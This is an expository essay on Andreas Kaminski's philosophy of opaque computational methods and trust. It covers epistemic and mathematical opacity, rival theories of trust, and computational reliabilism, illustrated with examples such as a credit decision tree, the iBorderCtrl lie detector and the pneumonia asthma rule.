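# Andreas Kaminski on whether trust in opaque computational methods can be justified

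## Learning machines and the problem of opacity, 2010 to 2019

Andreas Kaminski studies what happens to knowledge and trust when people depend on computations they cannot follow. Kaminski is professor of philosophy of science and technology at TU Darmstadt and a senior scientist at the High-Performance Computing Center Stuttgart (HLRS), and in 2018 led the centre's programme on the philosophy of computer simulation. *Looking Inside Simulation's Black Box*, HLRS's account of a workshop the programme held that November, sets out the question behind the work. Scientists who use simulations and machine learning often do not know exactly how their programs generate results, so how can anyone trust them with confidence?

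A computer simulation traces how a system changes over time by approximately solving the equations of a model. In machine learning, a program adjusts a model to fit a body of data, and people then apply the model to new cases. In 2004, the philosopher Paul Humphreys called the difficulty these methods share "epistemic opacity". The standard definition comes from his article *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2008), printed in 2009. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t exactly when X is ignorant, at that time, of at least one of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is *essentially* opaque to X when X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. Model opacity is this opacity in a computational model, where people cannot follow how the model gets from its input to its result.

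Humphreys named two sources of opacity, speed and complexity. A typical simulation at HLRS performs about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, and a person checking one every second would need about five billion years. Complexity makes a result opaque when it comes from many processes acting on one another at the same time and can't be described more briefly than the interaction itself. Humphreys included neural networks in this second category because nobody can tell directly what their inner units do after training.

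### Machines that change their own rule

Kaminski approached the problem from the philosophy of technology. In the 2010 book *Technik als Erwartung* ("Technology as Expectation"), Kaminski tied the dependability of machines to what their users can expect of them, and then took up learning machines in a 2014 essay. The clearest statement of the resulting view is Kaminski (2019), in *Gründe geben* ("Giving Reasons").

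A machine turns an input into an output by a rule. In classical technology the rule is supposed to stay constant, so that the same input always produces the same output. When someone presses a light switch, the light goes on. If it stays off, the user may conclude that something has broken. Engineers work hard to keep the rule fixed because planning, safety and everyday use depend on it.

In transclassical technology, a term Kaminski shares with the philosopher Christoph Hubig, the rule linking input to output changes. A learning algorithm improves its model of the data for some practical purpose, and each improvement alters that rule. The same input m yields p today and q or r next month, so people lose the repeatability on which they had based their dealings with machines. Kaminski adds that much depends on the level of description. A translation program still translates at the press of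 a button, even if its translation of a given sentence changes as it learns, so its users may notice the change only indirectly.

This affects two kinds of understanding. Practical understanding is knowing what follows m. Epistemic understanding is knowing why it follows, which means being able to give reasons for how the machine works. Ordinary users need only practical understanding. Kaminski takes from Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, the idea that technology relieves people of the need for epistemic understanding. For example, anyone can use Pythagoras's theorem to find the long side of a right-angled triangle without knowing the proof. Epistemic understanding becomes necessary when someone has to judge how well a device works or what consequences it may have. With classical technology, that person can ask an expert who understands the device's inner workings. With some learned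 models, even the expert, who knows how the training procedure works, cannot say in detail why a particular input led to a particular output.

Whether a machine's rule changes and whether experts can understand that rule are separate questions, which Kaminski's presentation barely distinguishes. An organisation can train a network, stop the training and use the result unchanged for years. Its rule is then as constant as a light switch's, but experts understand it no better.

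### A loan and a handwritten digit

*Gründe geben* shows the difference with two small examples. In the first, a bank wants to predict whether a new customer will repay a loan. It has records of past borrowers' age, sex, marital status, type of employment, savings, and report from the German credit agency Schufa, and of whether they repaid on time. The algorithm splits the borrowers by one attribute, then splits each group by another, and so on until the branches separate good risks from bad. The order of the splits matters because some attributes carry more information than others. For instance, the Schufa report may separate payers from defaulters better than sex does. The bank then tests the finished decision tree on records it has held back. Although nobody may be able to say whether the tree is the best one possible, a clerk can follow any applicant's path from the first branch to the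 result.

The second example is a neural network that reads handwritten digits, which Kaminski borrowed from an online video tutorial. A grid of 28 × 28 pixels lies over the digit, which gives 784 input neurons, each with a value from 0 (white) to 1 (black). Ten output neurons stand for the digits 0 to 9. Between them lie two hidden layers of 16 neurons each, and every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. Each connection has a weight, which sets how strongly one neuron affects another, and each neuron after the input layer has a bias, a number added to its total. The count runs as follows:

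| Part of the network | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, input to first hidden layer | 784 × 16 | 12,544 |
| Weights, first to second hidden layer | 16 × 16 | 256 |
| Weights, second hidden layer to output | 16 × 10 | 160 |
| Biases | 16 + 16 + 10 | 42 |
| Total | | 13,002 |

During training, the algorithm compares the network's answers with the correct ones and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, usually all of them at every step. Kaminski gives three reasons why the trained network is hard to understand. First, a weight doesn't represent anything beyond itself, whereas a branch of the tree represents savings or a credit report. Second, there are too many parameters for anyone to grasp the influence of each. Third, the parameters interact non-linearly, so the effect of each depends on the values of the others.

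The third reason seems the most important. A large decision tree could also contain thousands of numbers, but classifying one applicant uses only the few on a single path, while classifying one digit uses the whole network. This network is only a small example. The largest have trillions of weights, according to Buijsman and Durán (2024) in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*.

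### Insight and calculation

In the essay *Mathematische Opazität* ("Mathematical Opacity"), published in the yearbook *Arbeit und Spiel*, edited by Friedrich, Gehring and colleagues (2018), Kaminski, Michael Resch and Uwe Küster explain what can be missing even when all the numbers are there to read. They distinguish three kinds of opacity, two of them much older than the computer. Social opacity comes from the division of labour, because no member of a large research team has everyone else's expertise. Technical opacity comes from using tools, such as a software library, without retracing how they work. Both matter a great deal in simulation, but in principle someone can find the right expert or take the tool apart. The third kind, mathematical opacity, is new, and Kaminski, Resch and Küster find it only in simulation and in some forms of machine learning. With this kind, it is often uncertain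 whether any expert could help.

Their account rests on a remark by the physicist Richard Feynman, who held that people understand an equation when they can tell what will happen in given circumstances without solving it. Take the parabola f(x) = ax². Anyone with school algebra can see how the curve changes as a grows. It is also possible to put in numbers and work out the values, and the two approaches are interchangeable. Now take the equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz derived from a simplified model of moving air:

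x′ = −σx + σy
y′ = ρx − y − xz
z′ = −βz + xy

The equations are short and deterministic, but for certain values of σ, ρ and β, a tiny difference in the starting point grows into a large one. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a system has this property, but the proof does not tell them where the system will go, so they have to calculate. They can inspect each step of the calculation but cannot anticipate the behaviour of the whole. Kaminski, Resch and Küster call proof an internalist approach, because it works by insight into the system's structure, and calculation an externalist one.

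Most simulations in physics and engineering are of the second sort. Their equations rarely have exact solutions for realistic conditions, so programmers replace them with approximations on a grid of points. A coarse grid can hide real eddies in an ocean current or produce false ones, and often only comparison with measurements shows which has happened. The authors conclude that mathematics here relies on experience, in the form of a craftsman's knowledge of which procedures are reliable.

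Opacity becomes a problem when scientists try to repeat a result. The essay describes a climate program that researchers ran four times on the same machine with the same starting and boundary conditions. The four maps of water vapour near the equator differed visibly, and nobody could say why. The processors may have finished their parallel tasks in a different order each time, which would change the rounding of some numbers, and the equations would then have magnified the change. Or a programmer may have left a variable without a starting value somewhere in hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Running the program on another machine would not have resolved the question, because nobody could have told which result was correct.

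The case is weaker evidence for a specifically mathematical opacity than it looks, because if a programming error were responsible, the opacity would be technical. The authors grant that an explanation might be found, but reply that the scientists were still unable to retrace the steps. They also distinguish opacity that is provably permanent, as with Lorenz's system, from opacity whose permanence is unsettled, opacity that can be removed in principle but not in practice, and opacity that can be removed with ordinary effort. By 2019 Kaminski held that the new technology has three consequences for science: its methods become opaque, its results become harder to reproduce, and the form of justification changes, so that it depends more on reliability and less on insight.

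### How deep the opacity goes

Other philosophers accepted that opacity exists but disputed how it had been described. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, asks which elements of a process count as "epistemically relevant" in Humphreys's definition. If they are large, such as the state of the model at a given hour, scientists can know them all and the simulation is not opaque. If they are as small as single additions, it is doubtful that each one matters. Kaminski, Resch and Küster had raised a similar doubt but dropped it, arguing that nobody knows in advance which small errors will matter. Beisbart finds their reason unclear, but it has some force, because not knowing what is relevant is itself a gap in knowledge of the method.

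Beisbart's stronger point is that knowing every step would not be enough. A scientist who has checked each computation in a simulation may still not grasp how the steps fit together, or what would have happened had one of them come out differently. So Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. For example, one climate model predicted that sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Knowing why is not so hard, since it involves knowing the initial conditions, the model's assumptions, and that tests indicate the program solved the equations properly. Understanding why would require saying how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently, which is extremely difficult. Beisbart's definition comes close to Feynman's test, and it improves on Kaminski's version in one respect,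 because it lets people compare how opaque different methods are.

Boge and Grünke, in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, a preprint of 2019, press from the other side. Let R mean that an item of information i about a process is relevant to X, and K that X knows it at time t. Leaving out a clause about X's nature, their three levels are:

- opaque to X at t: ∃i (R ∧ ¬K)
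- essentially opaque to X: ∀t ∃i (R ∧ ¬K)
- fundamentally opaque: ∀X ∀t ∃i (R ∧ ¬K)

Every simulation and every network runs on an algorithm that someone could in principle read through. Laplace's demon, an imagined mind like ours but vastly more powerful, could work through all of it. This kind of opacity is therefore contingent on human limits, and people can reduce it. At ATLAS, one of the large particle experiments at CERN, some 250,000 lines of simulation code come with about 70,000 lines of commentary, and physicists continually test the parts and how they interact. Boge and Grünke agree with Kaminski and his co-authors that relying on colleagues and tools introduces new opacity, but they think what remains can become almost negligible.

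Machine learning is a harder case on their account, because its opacity has a second source besides complexity. Physicists write a simulation's code from a known model, whereas a network adjusts itself over what may be tens of thousands of rounds, and its final state keeps no record of how it got there. The two authors cite a search for new particles in which networks with five hidden layers, working from nearly raw measurements, outperformed shallower ones that could use quantities physicists had devised for the purpose, but gave less insight. The demon could still retrace every round of training, but they do not think this settles the matter for networks. According to Grünke's (2022) summary of their joint paper in *Computer-Based Methods of Knowledge Generation in Science*, the learned models themselves could be a source of fundamental opacity.

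The demon is a weaker objection to Kaminski than it first appears. Passing Feynman's test requires reaching the result without calculating it, and a being that runs every step has calculated it. Boge and Grünke concede in a footnote that execution alone need not bring insight. The ATLAS example is a better objection because it concerns people. It suggests that Kaminski is too pessimistic about simulations built from well-understood parts, but it gives much less reason for optimism about neural networks.

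Kaminski writes in *Gründe geben* that nothing rules out future mathematical techniques for following a network's decisions in far greater detail, though none was in sight in 2019. Research on interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside trained networks, has since partly provided such techniques. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced chains of intermediate steps between a question and a language model's answer. They reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even there the traces captured only some of the computation. The traces explain selected answers after the model has given them, but they are far from enough to predict what the model will do next.

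## Does trust have reasons, or is trust itself a reason? 2013 to 2023

People who can't follow how a method works must still depend on it, or on the people who vouch for it. Whether they can do so for good reasons depends on what trust is. Kaminski has worked on that question since 2013, mainly by studying trust between persons, and extended the answer to technology in 2026. In the lecture *Trust and AI*, Kaminski (2023) breaks trust into three parts. The person who trusts depends on another in a way that could lead to harm, accepts this dependence instead of trying to reduce it, and can justify accepting it. Philosophers disagree about what could justify accepting it. Kaminski named a 2017 essay after this disagreement, *Hat Vertrauen Gründe oder ist Vertrauen ein Grund?* ("Does Trust Have Reasons, or Is Trust a Reason?").

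The current debate started in 1986 with the philosopher Annette Baier's article *Trust and Antitrust*, which distinguished trust from reliance. Relying on something means counting on it to behave as expected. Trusting someone also involves moral expectations of that person, who can therefore betray the one who trusts them. Wiengarn (2022), in *Die Grammatik des Vertrauens* ("The Grammar of Trust"), illustrates the difference with Peter, who slams his front door at exactly eight every morning. A neighbour with an early appointment can rely on the noise instead of an alarm clock. If Peter is instead a flatmate who has agreed to wake the other at eight, the other can also trust him. The flatmate then has a complaint against Peter if he oversleeps, whereas the neighbour has only miscalculated.

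Baier also objected that philosophers had modelled trust on a contract between equals, which poorly fits trust between parents and children. Many later writers concluded that different relationships involve different kinds of trust, each with its own theory. Kaminski resisted this conclusion in an essay for Hirsch, Bojanić and Radinković's *Vertrauen und Transparenz* (2013) ("Trust and Transparency"). Splitting trust into two kinds removes any contradiction in an account of it, but Kaminski thought this too easy because it also discards whatever one might have learned from the contradiction.

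### Trust as a forecast

On the evidential view, trust is a prediction. In the lecture *Concepts of Trust*, Kaminski (2023) describes a person A as trustworthy if A is more likely than not to behave as another person, B, wishes. B's evidence may be A's track record. David Hume proposed in the eighteenth century that people judge others by how often their statements have turned out to be true, and credit agencies score borrowers on how they have repaid. B may also use indicators, such as a facial expression or an applicant's address and number of children, or consider what A stands to gain or lose.

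The sociologist James Coleman compared the decision to trust to a bet. Let p be the probability that the other person comes through, G the possible gain and L the possible loss. The bet is worth taking when

p × G > (1 − p) × L

which is the same as p > L / (G + L).

Suppose Anna has promised to drive Ben to the airport. If she turns up, Ben saves €60 on a taxi, and if she doesn't, he misses the flight and loses €300. So he should trust her if the probability that she'll come is above 300/360, or about 0.83. She has kept 19 of her last 20 promises to him, which gives a probability of 0.95, so he should trust her. Kaminski's 2013 essay gives the threshold for theories that weigh gains and losses in this way as 0.5, but that is right only if the gain and the loss are equal.

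Anna doesn't come, and her record falls to 19 out of 21, or 0.90. That is still above 0.83, so by this calculation Ben should ask her again next time and has no grounds for complaint. Kaminski objects that this reduces betrayal to surprise. Someone who expects water to boil at 70 °C and finds that it doesn't will drop the expectation. Ben would revise his estimate of Anna in the same way, and any fault would lie in the estimate. The calculation leaves out a distinction that Kaminski takes from the philosopher Paul Faulkner, between expecting that Anna will come and expecting it *of* her.

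A defender of the evidential view could answer that Anna broke a promise, which is wrong whatever Ben's trust consisted of. His anger would then be about the broken promise, and his trust could still be a forecast. In a 2026 chapter for Bücker, Düwell and colleagues' *Trust, Responsibility, and Digital Governance*, Kaminski grants that people who reason like game theorists can feel wronged, but argues that this feeling shows they relate to the other person in a way that isn't purely predictive. That seems right about Ben, but it doesn't settle whether the non-predictive element is part of trust or only accompanies it.

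Surveillance is a harder case for the evidential view. Someone who reads Anna's diary, follows her everywhere and threatens her with severe penalties has excellent grounds for predicting what she'll do. If trust is a prediction, these are also grounds for trusting her, and more spying would justify more trust. Yet most people would say anyone who treats Anna like this does not trust her. Kaminski makes this argument in his 2020 habilitation thesis (a second thesis that qualifies German academics for a professorship) and again in a 2023 essay on the experience of broken trust.

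The same reasoning leads to a paradox. If Ben watches Anna's car on his phone as it turns into his street, he no longer has to trust her to come. So the better the evidence, the less room there is for trust, and complete evidence would leave none. Kaminski calls this absurd because it implies that nobody can trust a supremely trustworthy person, when the evidence was meant to show that Anna is trustworthy. However, the argument confuses two kinds of evidence. Her location on the phone shows Ben what she is doing, which makes trust unnecessary. Twenty years of friendship are evidence of what she is like, but she could still decide not to come, so he still has to trust her.

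### Where the evidence comes from

In 2013 Kaminski did not yet hold the virtue view, and came close to denying that trust rests on reasons at all. The philosopher Bernd Lahno had argued, against evidential theorists, that people expect a good outcome because they trust, not the other way round. This would explain why trust matters most when the chances are unclear, at a probability of 0.5 or even 0.4, and why people who trust feel certain anyway. Kaminski summed this up by saying that trust turns 0.5 into 1.

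Kaminski developed his idea of trust as a *risikoloses Risiko* ("riskless risk") from an example by another philosopher, Olli Lagerspetz. Someone who lets a friend stay overnight doesn't worry about the knives in the flat, and would find the thought grotesque. Lagerspetz concluded that trusting consists in not seeing certain risks. Kaminski replied that this makes trust indistinguishable from ignorance. Someone who eats a genetically modified tomato without worrying trusts genetic engineering if they know the tomato is modified, but not if they don't. So people who trust must be aware of a risk, and their trust must also cancel it.

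On this account, familiarity, reputation, law and the threat of sanctions reduce the need for trust. For example, a buyer who sees that an online seller has satisfied every previous customer has little need to trust the seller, but may have to trust the ratings instead. Kaminski admitted that people easily mix such reasons with trust in daily life, and that many of the reasons exist only because somebody trusted first. But if every good reason replaces trust, it is unclear how anyone could trust wisely.

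Lahno also argued that what people accept as evidence already depends on whether they trust its source. The lecture's example is Barack Obama's birth certificate. The White House published the full document, but people who distrusted Obama, Donald Trump among them, could dismiss it as a fraud. Track records have a similar weakness, because people usually learn about them from others, whom they have to trust.

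The philosopher C. A. J. Coady went further and argued that trust can't start from evidence alone. Suppose people can learn only from experience how far to trust what others say. Then they could in principle find that statements and facts don't match at all. But nobody could learn a language in which they didn't match, and without a language there would be no statements to check. Kaminski concludes with Coady that, since people do have a language, they are by and large right to trust others even before they have any evidence.

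This counts against the idea that a person could build up all trust from private observation. But it does little to help Ben decide whether to trust Anna. A community can share a language even if it contains many liars, so evidential theorists could accept Coady's starting point and still use evidence to distinguish honest people from liars. Kaminski's 2026 chapter lists Coady among the evidential theorists.

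### Taking someone's word

The assurance view starts from Ben's relationship with Anna instead of his information about her. Its main advocate, the philosopher Richard Moran, distinguishes trusting in *something* from trusting *you*. When Anna tells Ben that she'll be there at six, she freely offers to take responsibility for his belief that she'll come, and he responds by trusting her. He needs no separate evidence, because trust is itself his reason for believing her. An entry in her diary couldn't give him this kind of reason, since she didn't offer it to him. If she doesn't come, he can hold it against her, because she chose to accept that responsibility.

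Kaminski objects that if trust is itself the reason, there is no reason to trust. A stranger at a bus stop who made Ben the same offer in the same words would take responsibility just as Anna did, and Ben couldn't say why he accepted her assurance but would refuse the stranger's. He couldn't even say why he trusts his best friend, which, Kaminski adds, might hurt the friend. He also couldn't learn anything from the missed flight, because he had made no judgement to correct. Trust would be a matter of chance and would look just like naivety.

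The objection may be unfair to some assurance theorists. They could let Ben use evidence to rule out people with a record of lying, and still hold that what he accepts from Anna is her word. But they would have to explain how this use of evidence fits with the assurance. Kaminski states the objection more carefully in his 2026 chapter, where he argues that most versions of the theory fail to connect the moral side of trust with the evidence for it.

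### Trust as the ascription of a virtue

On Kaminski's virtue view, people who trust someone ascribe a virtue to that person. The subtitle of the 2017 essay already announces a "(dialectical) virtue theory", in translation, of trust and trustworthiness. The 2023 lecture sets out what it takes for B to ascribe the virtue to A:

1. B recognises something in A's behaviour that justifies the ascription.
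2. A recognises the behaviour as virtuous.
3. B recognises it as virtuous too.
4. A and B recognise each other as trustworthy and trusting.

In step 1, Anna's 19 kept promises count as evidence of her character, which is more than a success rate. Step 2 requires that she keep her promises because she thinks promises matter, which excludes people who only pretend to have a virtue. Kaminski's example is a colleague who is friendly as long as the boss is in the room. The friendliness may be regular, but it is a strategy, so it is no evidence of a virtue. Step 3 likewise requires Ben to see something good in loyalty. Otherwise he can still predict that Anna will be loyal, but he is only describing a mechanism that happens to suit him. Kaminski explains step 4 least. Presumably Anna has to understand that Ben is trusting her, and Ben has to understand that she accepts this.

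"Recognise" here covers two German verbs that Kaminski paired in the title of a 2018 essay on trust: *erkennen*, to perceive or come to know something, and *anerkennen*, to acknowledge it as valid. Step 1 is mostly perceiving, and the later steps are mostly acknowledging. The evidential view can account only for the perceiving and the assurance view only for the acknowledging, but Kaminski holds that we can't separate the two when we describe someone as trustworthy.

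This lets Ben ask both "How could I have been so mistaken about you?" and "How could you?" when Anna doesn't turn up. He may have misjudged her character, and she may have failed to live up to a standard they both accept, so he can both learn from the episode and blame her for it. An evidential theorist can make sense only of what he learns, while an assurance theorist can make sense only of his blaming her.

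Kaminski changed his position on this point. In the 2013 essay, he argued that people who search for overlooked warning signs after a betrayal encourage a confusion between trust and the reasons for it. In his later work, he treats their search as half of what a theory of trust has to explain. The later position fits better with how people behave. It also makes sense of excuses, although Kaminski does not make this point himself. If Anna had an accident on the way, neither of Ben's questions is appropriate, because her absence reveals nothing about her character, even though a simple track record would still be 19 out of 21.

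In his habilitation thesis, *Die verwickelte Einfachheit von Vertrauen* ("The Entangled Simplicity of Trust"), Kaminski goes further. According to his profile page, he tries to show that the different models of trust contradict each other and that people must nevertheless accept them together. The four steps don't obviously need a claim this strong. Evidence about Anna's character is compatible with a standard she shares with Ben, unless someone treats either one as the whole of trust.

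The choice between these theories also affects software, because anyone who represents trust in a program has to decide what it is. Kaminski's 2019 essay *Begriffe in Modellen* ("Concepts in Models") examines how trust is modelled in computer simulations and machine learning, and compares these models with the history of theories about trust. The evidential view is by far the easiest to program. A simulated agent can store a probability for each partner and cooperate above some threshold, as in Coleman's bet, and a credit model can calculate such a probability from past loans. A partner's free acceptance of responsibility, or a shared recognition of a virtue, seems much harder to program. These models may predict very well who will cooperate, but calling their output "trust" assumes that the evidential view is right.

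### Calculating people and distant experts

Philosophers disagree over whether it can be appropriate to trust people without judging them trustworthy. Voluntarists think it can. For instance, parents may leave a teenager in charge of the house, hoping the teenager will respond by acting responsibly. Non-voluntarists tie the reasons for trust to the other person's trustworthiness. Step 1 and the objection to Moran both put Kaminski on the non-voluntarist side.

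The 2013 essay leaves some room for the will. People sometimes resolve to trust and fail, but not for lack of skill, unlike someone who fails to play a tune. Kaminski compares trusting to forgiving and to falling asleep, which people can be ready for but can't bring about just by doing something. This doesn't help much with the teenager, who has not yet given the parents any evidence of the virtue. On the virtue view, the parents are probably acting as if they trusted, in order to make real trust possible later.

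Competence raises a different problem, because a doctor may be honest, careful and kind and still misread a scan. It seems that patients must therefore judge a doctor competent before they can appropriately trust her, but few patients are able to judge this. One solution is to make competence a condition of reliability and leave it out of trustworthiness. This would suit the virtue view, which is about character. But it would limit what the view can justify, because a patient needs the right diagnosis as well as a doctor who means well.

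Wiengarn, who describes the thesis as in the spirit of Kaminski's work, raises what may be the hardest problem for any theory of this kind. On the usual account, trust differs from reliance because people who trust have a normative expectation of the other person and credit that person with good motives. Wiengarn thinks both conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because a calculating person can know that Anna is loyal and use her loyalty as one more variable in predicting what she'll do.

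Such a person could pass most of Kaminski's test. A calculating Ben could have good evidence of Anna's loyalty, she could value it sincerely, and he could agree that loyalty is good. Only the mutual recognition in step 4 seems able to exclude him. Wiengarn's own theory builds on mutual recognition. It keeps trustworthiness as a virtue but treats trust as a way of recognising the other person. The publisher of Wiengarn's 2025 book version, also called *Die Grammatik des Vertrauens*, presents it as a theory of recognition that includes the epistemic side of trust.

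Kaminski concedes that the virtue view does little to help people decide whom to trust, because virtue is hard to tell from strategy. Familiarity usually helps, since people eventually see how someone acts when the boss is away. But people in modern societies depend on scientists, doctors and lawyers they'll never know well. Kaminski quotes the sociologist Georg Simmel, who observed in 1908 that modern life rests on countless assumptions individuals can't check, and that even most researchers have to use results they can't verify. Kaminski's answer is that trust has to develop socially, within communities. For a patient, this means accepting other people's judgement of a radiologist the patient may never meet. It is hard to see how the patient and the radiologist could recognise each other as step 4 requires.

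## Reliability as a substitute for insight, 2018 to 2023

A patient who can't judge a radiologist may still learn how often the radiologist's diagnoses are right. People can ask the same about a computer program whose workings nobody can follow. Durán and Formanek (2018) built a theory on this idea in *Grounds for trust*. Their theory, computational reliabilism, holds that people are justified in believing the results of an opaque method if the method is reliable. Formanek worked at HLRS, like Kaminski, and the two sides' views were close at first. Durán and Formanek list the essay on mathematical opacity by Kaminski, Resch and Küster among earlier works that had suggested reliability as the answer to opacity without fully developing the idea.

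### Justification from outside

Durán and Formanek adapted a theory by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In their version, the process is a reliable simulation. If the simulation leads a person to believe a statement about its results at a given time, that person is justified in believing the statement at that time.

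Reliability here is a tendency, so one success does not establish it. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it likely that the next will be good, but a lucky cup from a bad machine does not. The drinker does not need to know how the machine works. Durán and Formanek accept that no human could survey all the steps of a typical simulation, and conclude that the evidence for its reliability must come from procedures outside the simulation.

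Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. The most secure is verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves the model's equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements. The second is robustness analysis, in which researchers build different models of the same thing and see whether they agree. For instance, two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy, one representing individual people and the other movement between regions, closely agreed on when the epidemic would peak, although the regional one put the share of people affected 5 to 10% higher. The third is the history of successful and failed implementations, since programmers tend to keep techniques that have worked. The fourth is the knowledge of experts, who choose the assumptions and judge whether the results are plausible. Durán and Formanek consider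 expert knowledge weak on its own, but climate science relies heavily on it because data for validation are scarce.

Goldman's theory does not require anyone to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek think this is too lenient for science. They hold that a researcher who relies on a verification procedure must be able to give reasons for thinking it reliable. Those reasons will usually depend on further methods, which must be reliable in turn. Durán and Formanek admit in a footnote that they can't say where this chain ends.

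The theory also fits simulations better than machine learning, because programmers have no equations to check a trained network against. In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan point out that deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, lacks the mathematical foundations that formal guarantees would need. They also suspect that the theory presupposes what it is meant to provide. Past successes and expert judgement are good evidence in fields where people already know how to use such models, but in courts and hospitals, introducing machine learning unsettles the standards by which experts would judge it.

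### What counts as a reason

In *Gründe geben*, Kaminski accepts that reliability can justify the use of an opaque method. This justification is external, unlike the internal justification provided by insight of the kind a proof gives. Advanced machine learning often allows only external justification, and Kaminski asks whether that is enough when the result is a decision about a person.

Anyone who calls something a decision accepts that others may ask for reasons, even though people often decide without giving any, and the reasons they do give may be poor. Unlike causes, which can be necessary or sufficient, reasons can be good or bad. If a learned model selects job applicants and nobody can follow how, the only answer anyone can give a rejected applicant who asks why is that the model is usually right. Kaminski asks how good a reason this is, and whether it is the right kind of reason.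 Critics of algorithms usually concentrate on the first question, for example when they study bias.

Kaminski's main example is iBorderCtrl, an EU pilot project that included a lie detector for people entering from outside the EU. An avatar interviews the traveller while sensors record tiny facial movements, and a learned model estimates the probability that the traveller is lying. In related studies, researchers simulated such interviews with volunteers. Kaminski doubts that this is a valid test, because someone who lies for a study may behave differently from someone whose future depends on entering the EU.

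Kaminski assumes, for the sake of argument, that the detector has an unrealistically high detection rate of 95% and that human officers do worse. Even a 95% detection rate can make the reason for trusting the detector look stronger than it is. Suppose that 100 out of every 10,000 travellers lie, and that the detector catches 95% of the liars but also flags 5% of the honest travellers. It then flags 95 liars and 495 honest people, so about five in six of the people it flags are telling the truth.

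Kaminski mainly asks whether reliability is the right kind of reason for trust, and explores this with three imaginary cases. In one, a judge has no compelling evidence against a defendant but convicts because a correct statistic shows that 95% of defendants are guilty. Kaminski considers the verdict unjustified, and would even if the figure were 98%, because the statistic describes a group, while the court has to decide about an individual. By contrast, reliability is enough for a thermometer or a car, because they aren't used to decide whether someone is guilty.

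The comparison with the lie detector is inexact because the judge's statistic is the same for every defendant, whereas the detector responds to the individual traveller's face. Fingerprint experts also rely on general knowledge about how often prints match, so relying on statistics can't be what makes evidence inappropriate.

In the next case, the police use a method nobody can follow and identify the culprit correctly 99.5% of the time. In the remaining cases, they accuse someone whose innocence would be obvious if anyone could review the investigation. Neural networks make mistakes of this sort. Kaminski cites an experiment by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio in which barely visible changes to an image led a network to classify a washing machine as a safe or a loudspeaker.

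Finally, Kaminski imagines police who are never wrong. Nobody has reason to doubt that the accused did it, yet Kaminski thinks something is still missing, because nobody can see what connects this person with the deed. A fingerprint would show that the accused touched the object, even if the court didn't understand the laboratory's methods, but the infallible police supply only a name. Most of the argument depends on this case, which involves neither errors nor the difference between a group and an individual. But the case rests on an intuition, which people may not share if they care only that the courts punish the right person.

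Kaminski answers two objections. The first, often made by developers, is that their systems only support human decisions. Kaminski replies that in practice the decision tends to pass to the system, and that medical staff who depart from its recommendation can come under pressure to justify themselves. The second objection is that people are opaque too, and can even lie about their reasons. Kaminski grants this but argues that people can still be questioned and morally criticized for what they say, including when they are vague or seem to be hiding something. A network's record of success gives the affected person nothing comparable to question.

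Kaminski does not argue that reliability is always the wrong kind of reason to trust a method, and sees nothing wrong with a doctor who uses a laboratory test without understanding in detail how it works. Kaminski is less sure about a learned system making medical decisions that mix professional, economic and legal considerations.

### Who counts the successes?

In the 2023 lecture *Trust and AI*, Kaminski adds pragmatic opacity to model opacity. A system is pragmatically opaque when people can't tell what effects it has where it is used, or how good those effects are. For example, if a search engine learns a user's preferences, the user has little to judge the results against, because the web, the learned model and the preferences all keep changing. Kaminski then considers three simple answers to the question of how to recognise a trustworthy system: measure its reliability, ask experts,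 or inspect its quality oneself.

Measuring reliability has clear attractions. It rests on knowledge, it allows direct comparison between systems, engineers have established methods for it, and model opacity usually doesn't get in the way. Kaminski takes reliability to mean accuracy that holds up on new and noisy data, and sets it beside Hume's measure of a trustworthy person:

- Hume's track record = number of true statements / number of all statements
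- Reliability of a model = number of correct classifications / number of all classifications

Kaminski's objection to track records applies to both figures, because people usually have to trust others for them. Suppose a hospital reads that a program classified 9,400 of 10,000 scans correctly, or 94%. The hospital has to trust the people who decided what the correct answers were and the people who counted and reported the results. It also has to trust that the developers never used the test scans to choose the model, because doing so tends to make the estimate too high, as Grote and colleagues explain. A patient with a single scan can't estimate the rate, and a doctor who checked 100 scans and found 94 classified correctly could only place it between about 88% and 97%. The doctor would also need someone else's biopsies to know which classifications were correct.

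Asking experts makes this dependence explicit but doesn't remove it. Experts disagree, are sometimes careless and occasionally commit misconduct. As Lahno argued, whether people accept experts' evidence also already depends on whether they trust those experts. Few people have the skill and resources to inspect the system themselves, and even they may miss subtle errors.

The 94% figure still has value, since a figure can be accurate whoever reports it. Kaminski's argument shows that measuring reliability can't replace trust in people, but it does not show that the measurements are poor evidence.

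### The asthma rule

The lecture's main example shows how a good score can mislead even the experts who calculated it. In the mid-1990s, researchers including the computer scientist Rich Caruana tried to predict which pneumonia patients were at high risk of dying, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. By Kaminski's account, they had data on about 15,000 patients. They compared several kinds of model, and a neural network performed best. Verma and Gill (2021), summarising the later paper *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Koch and colleagues, 2015), give the network's AUC score as 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived.

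A colleague had trained a less accurate model on the same problem. It produced readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, explains that the pattern was real. Asthmatics tended to seek care sooner, and doctors considered them high-risk and treated them aggressively, often in intensive care. This treatment lowered their death rate below that of other patients. A hospital that sent asthmatics home because of their low risk would have withheld the treatment that lowered it.

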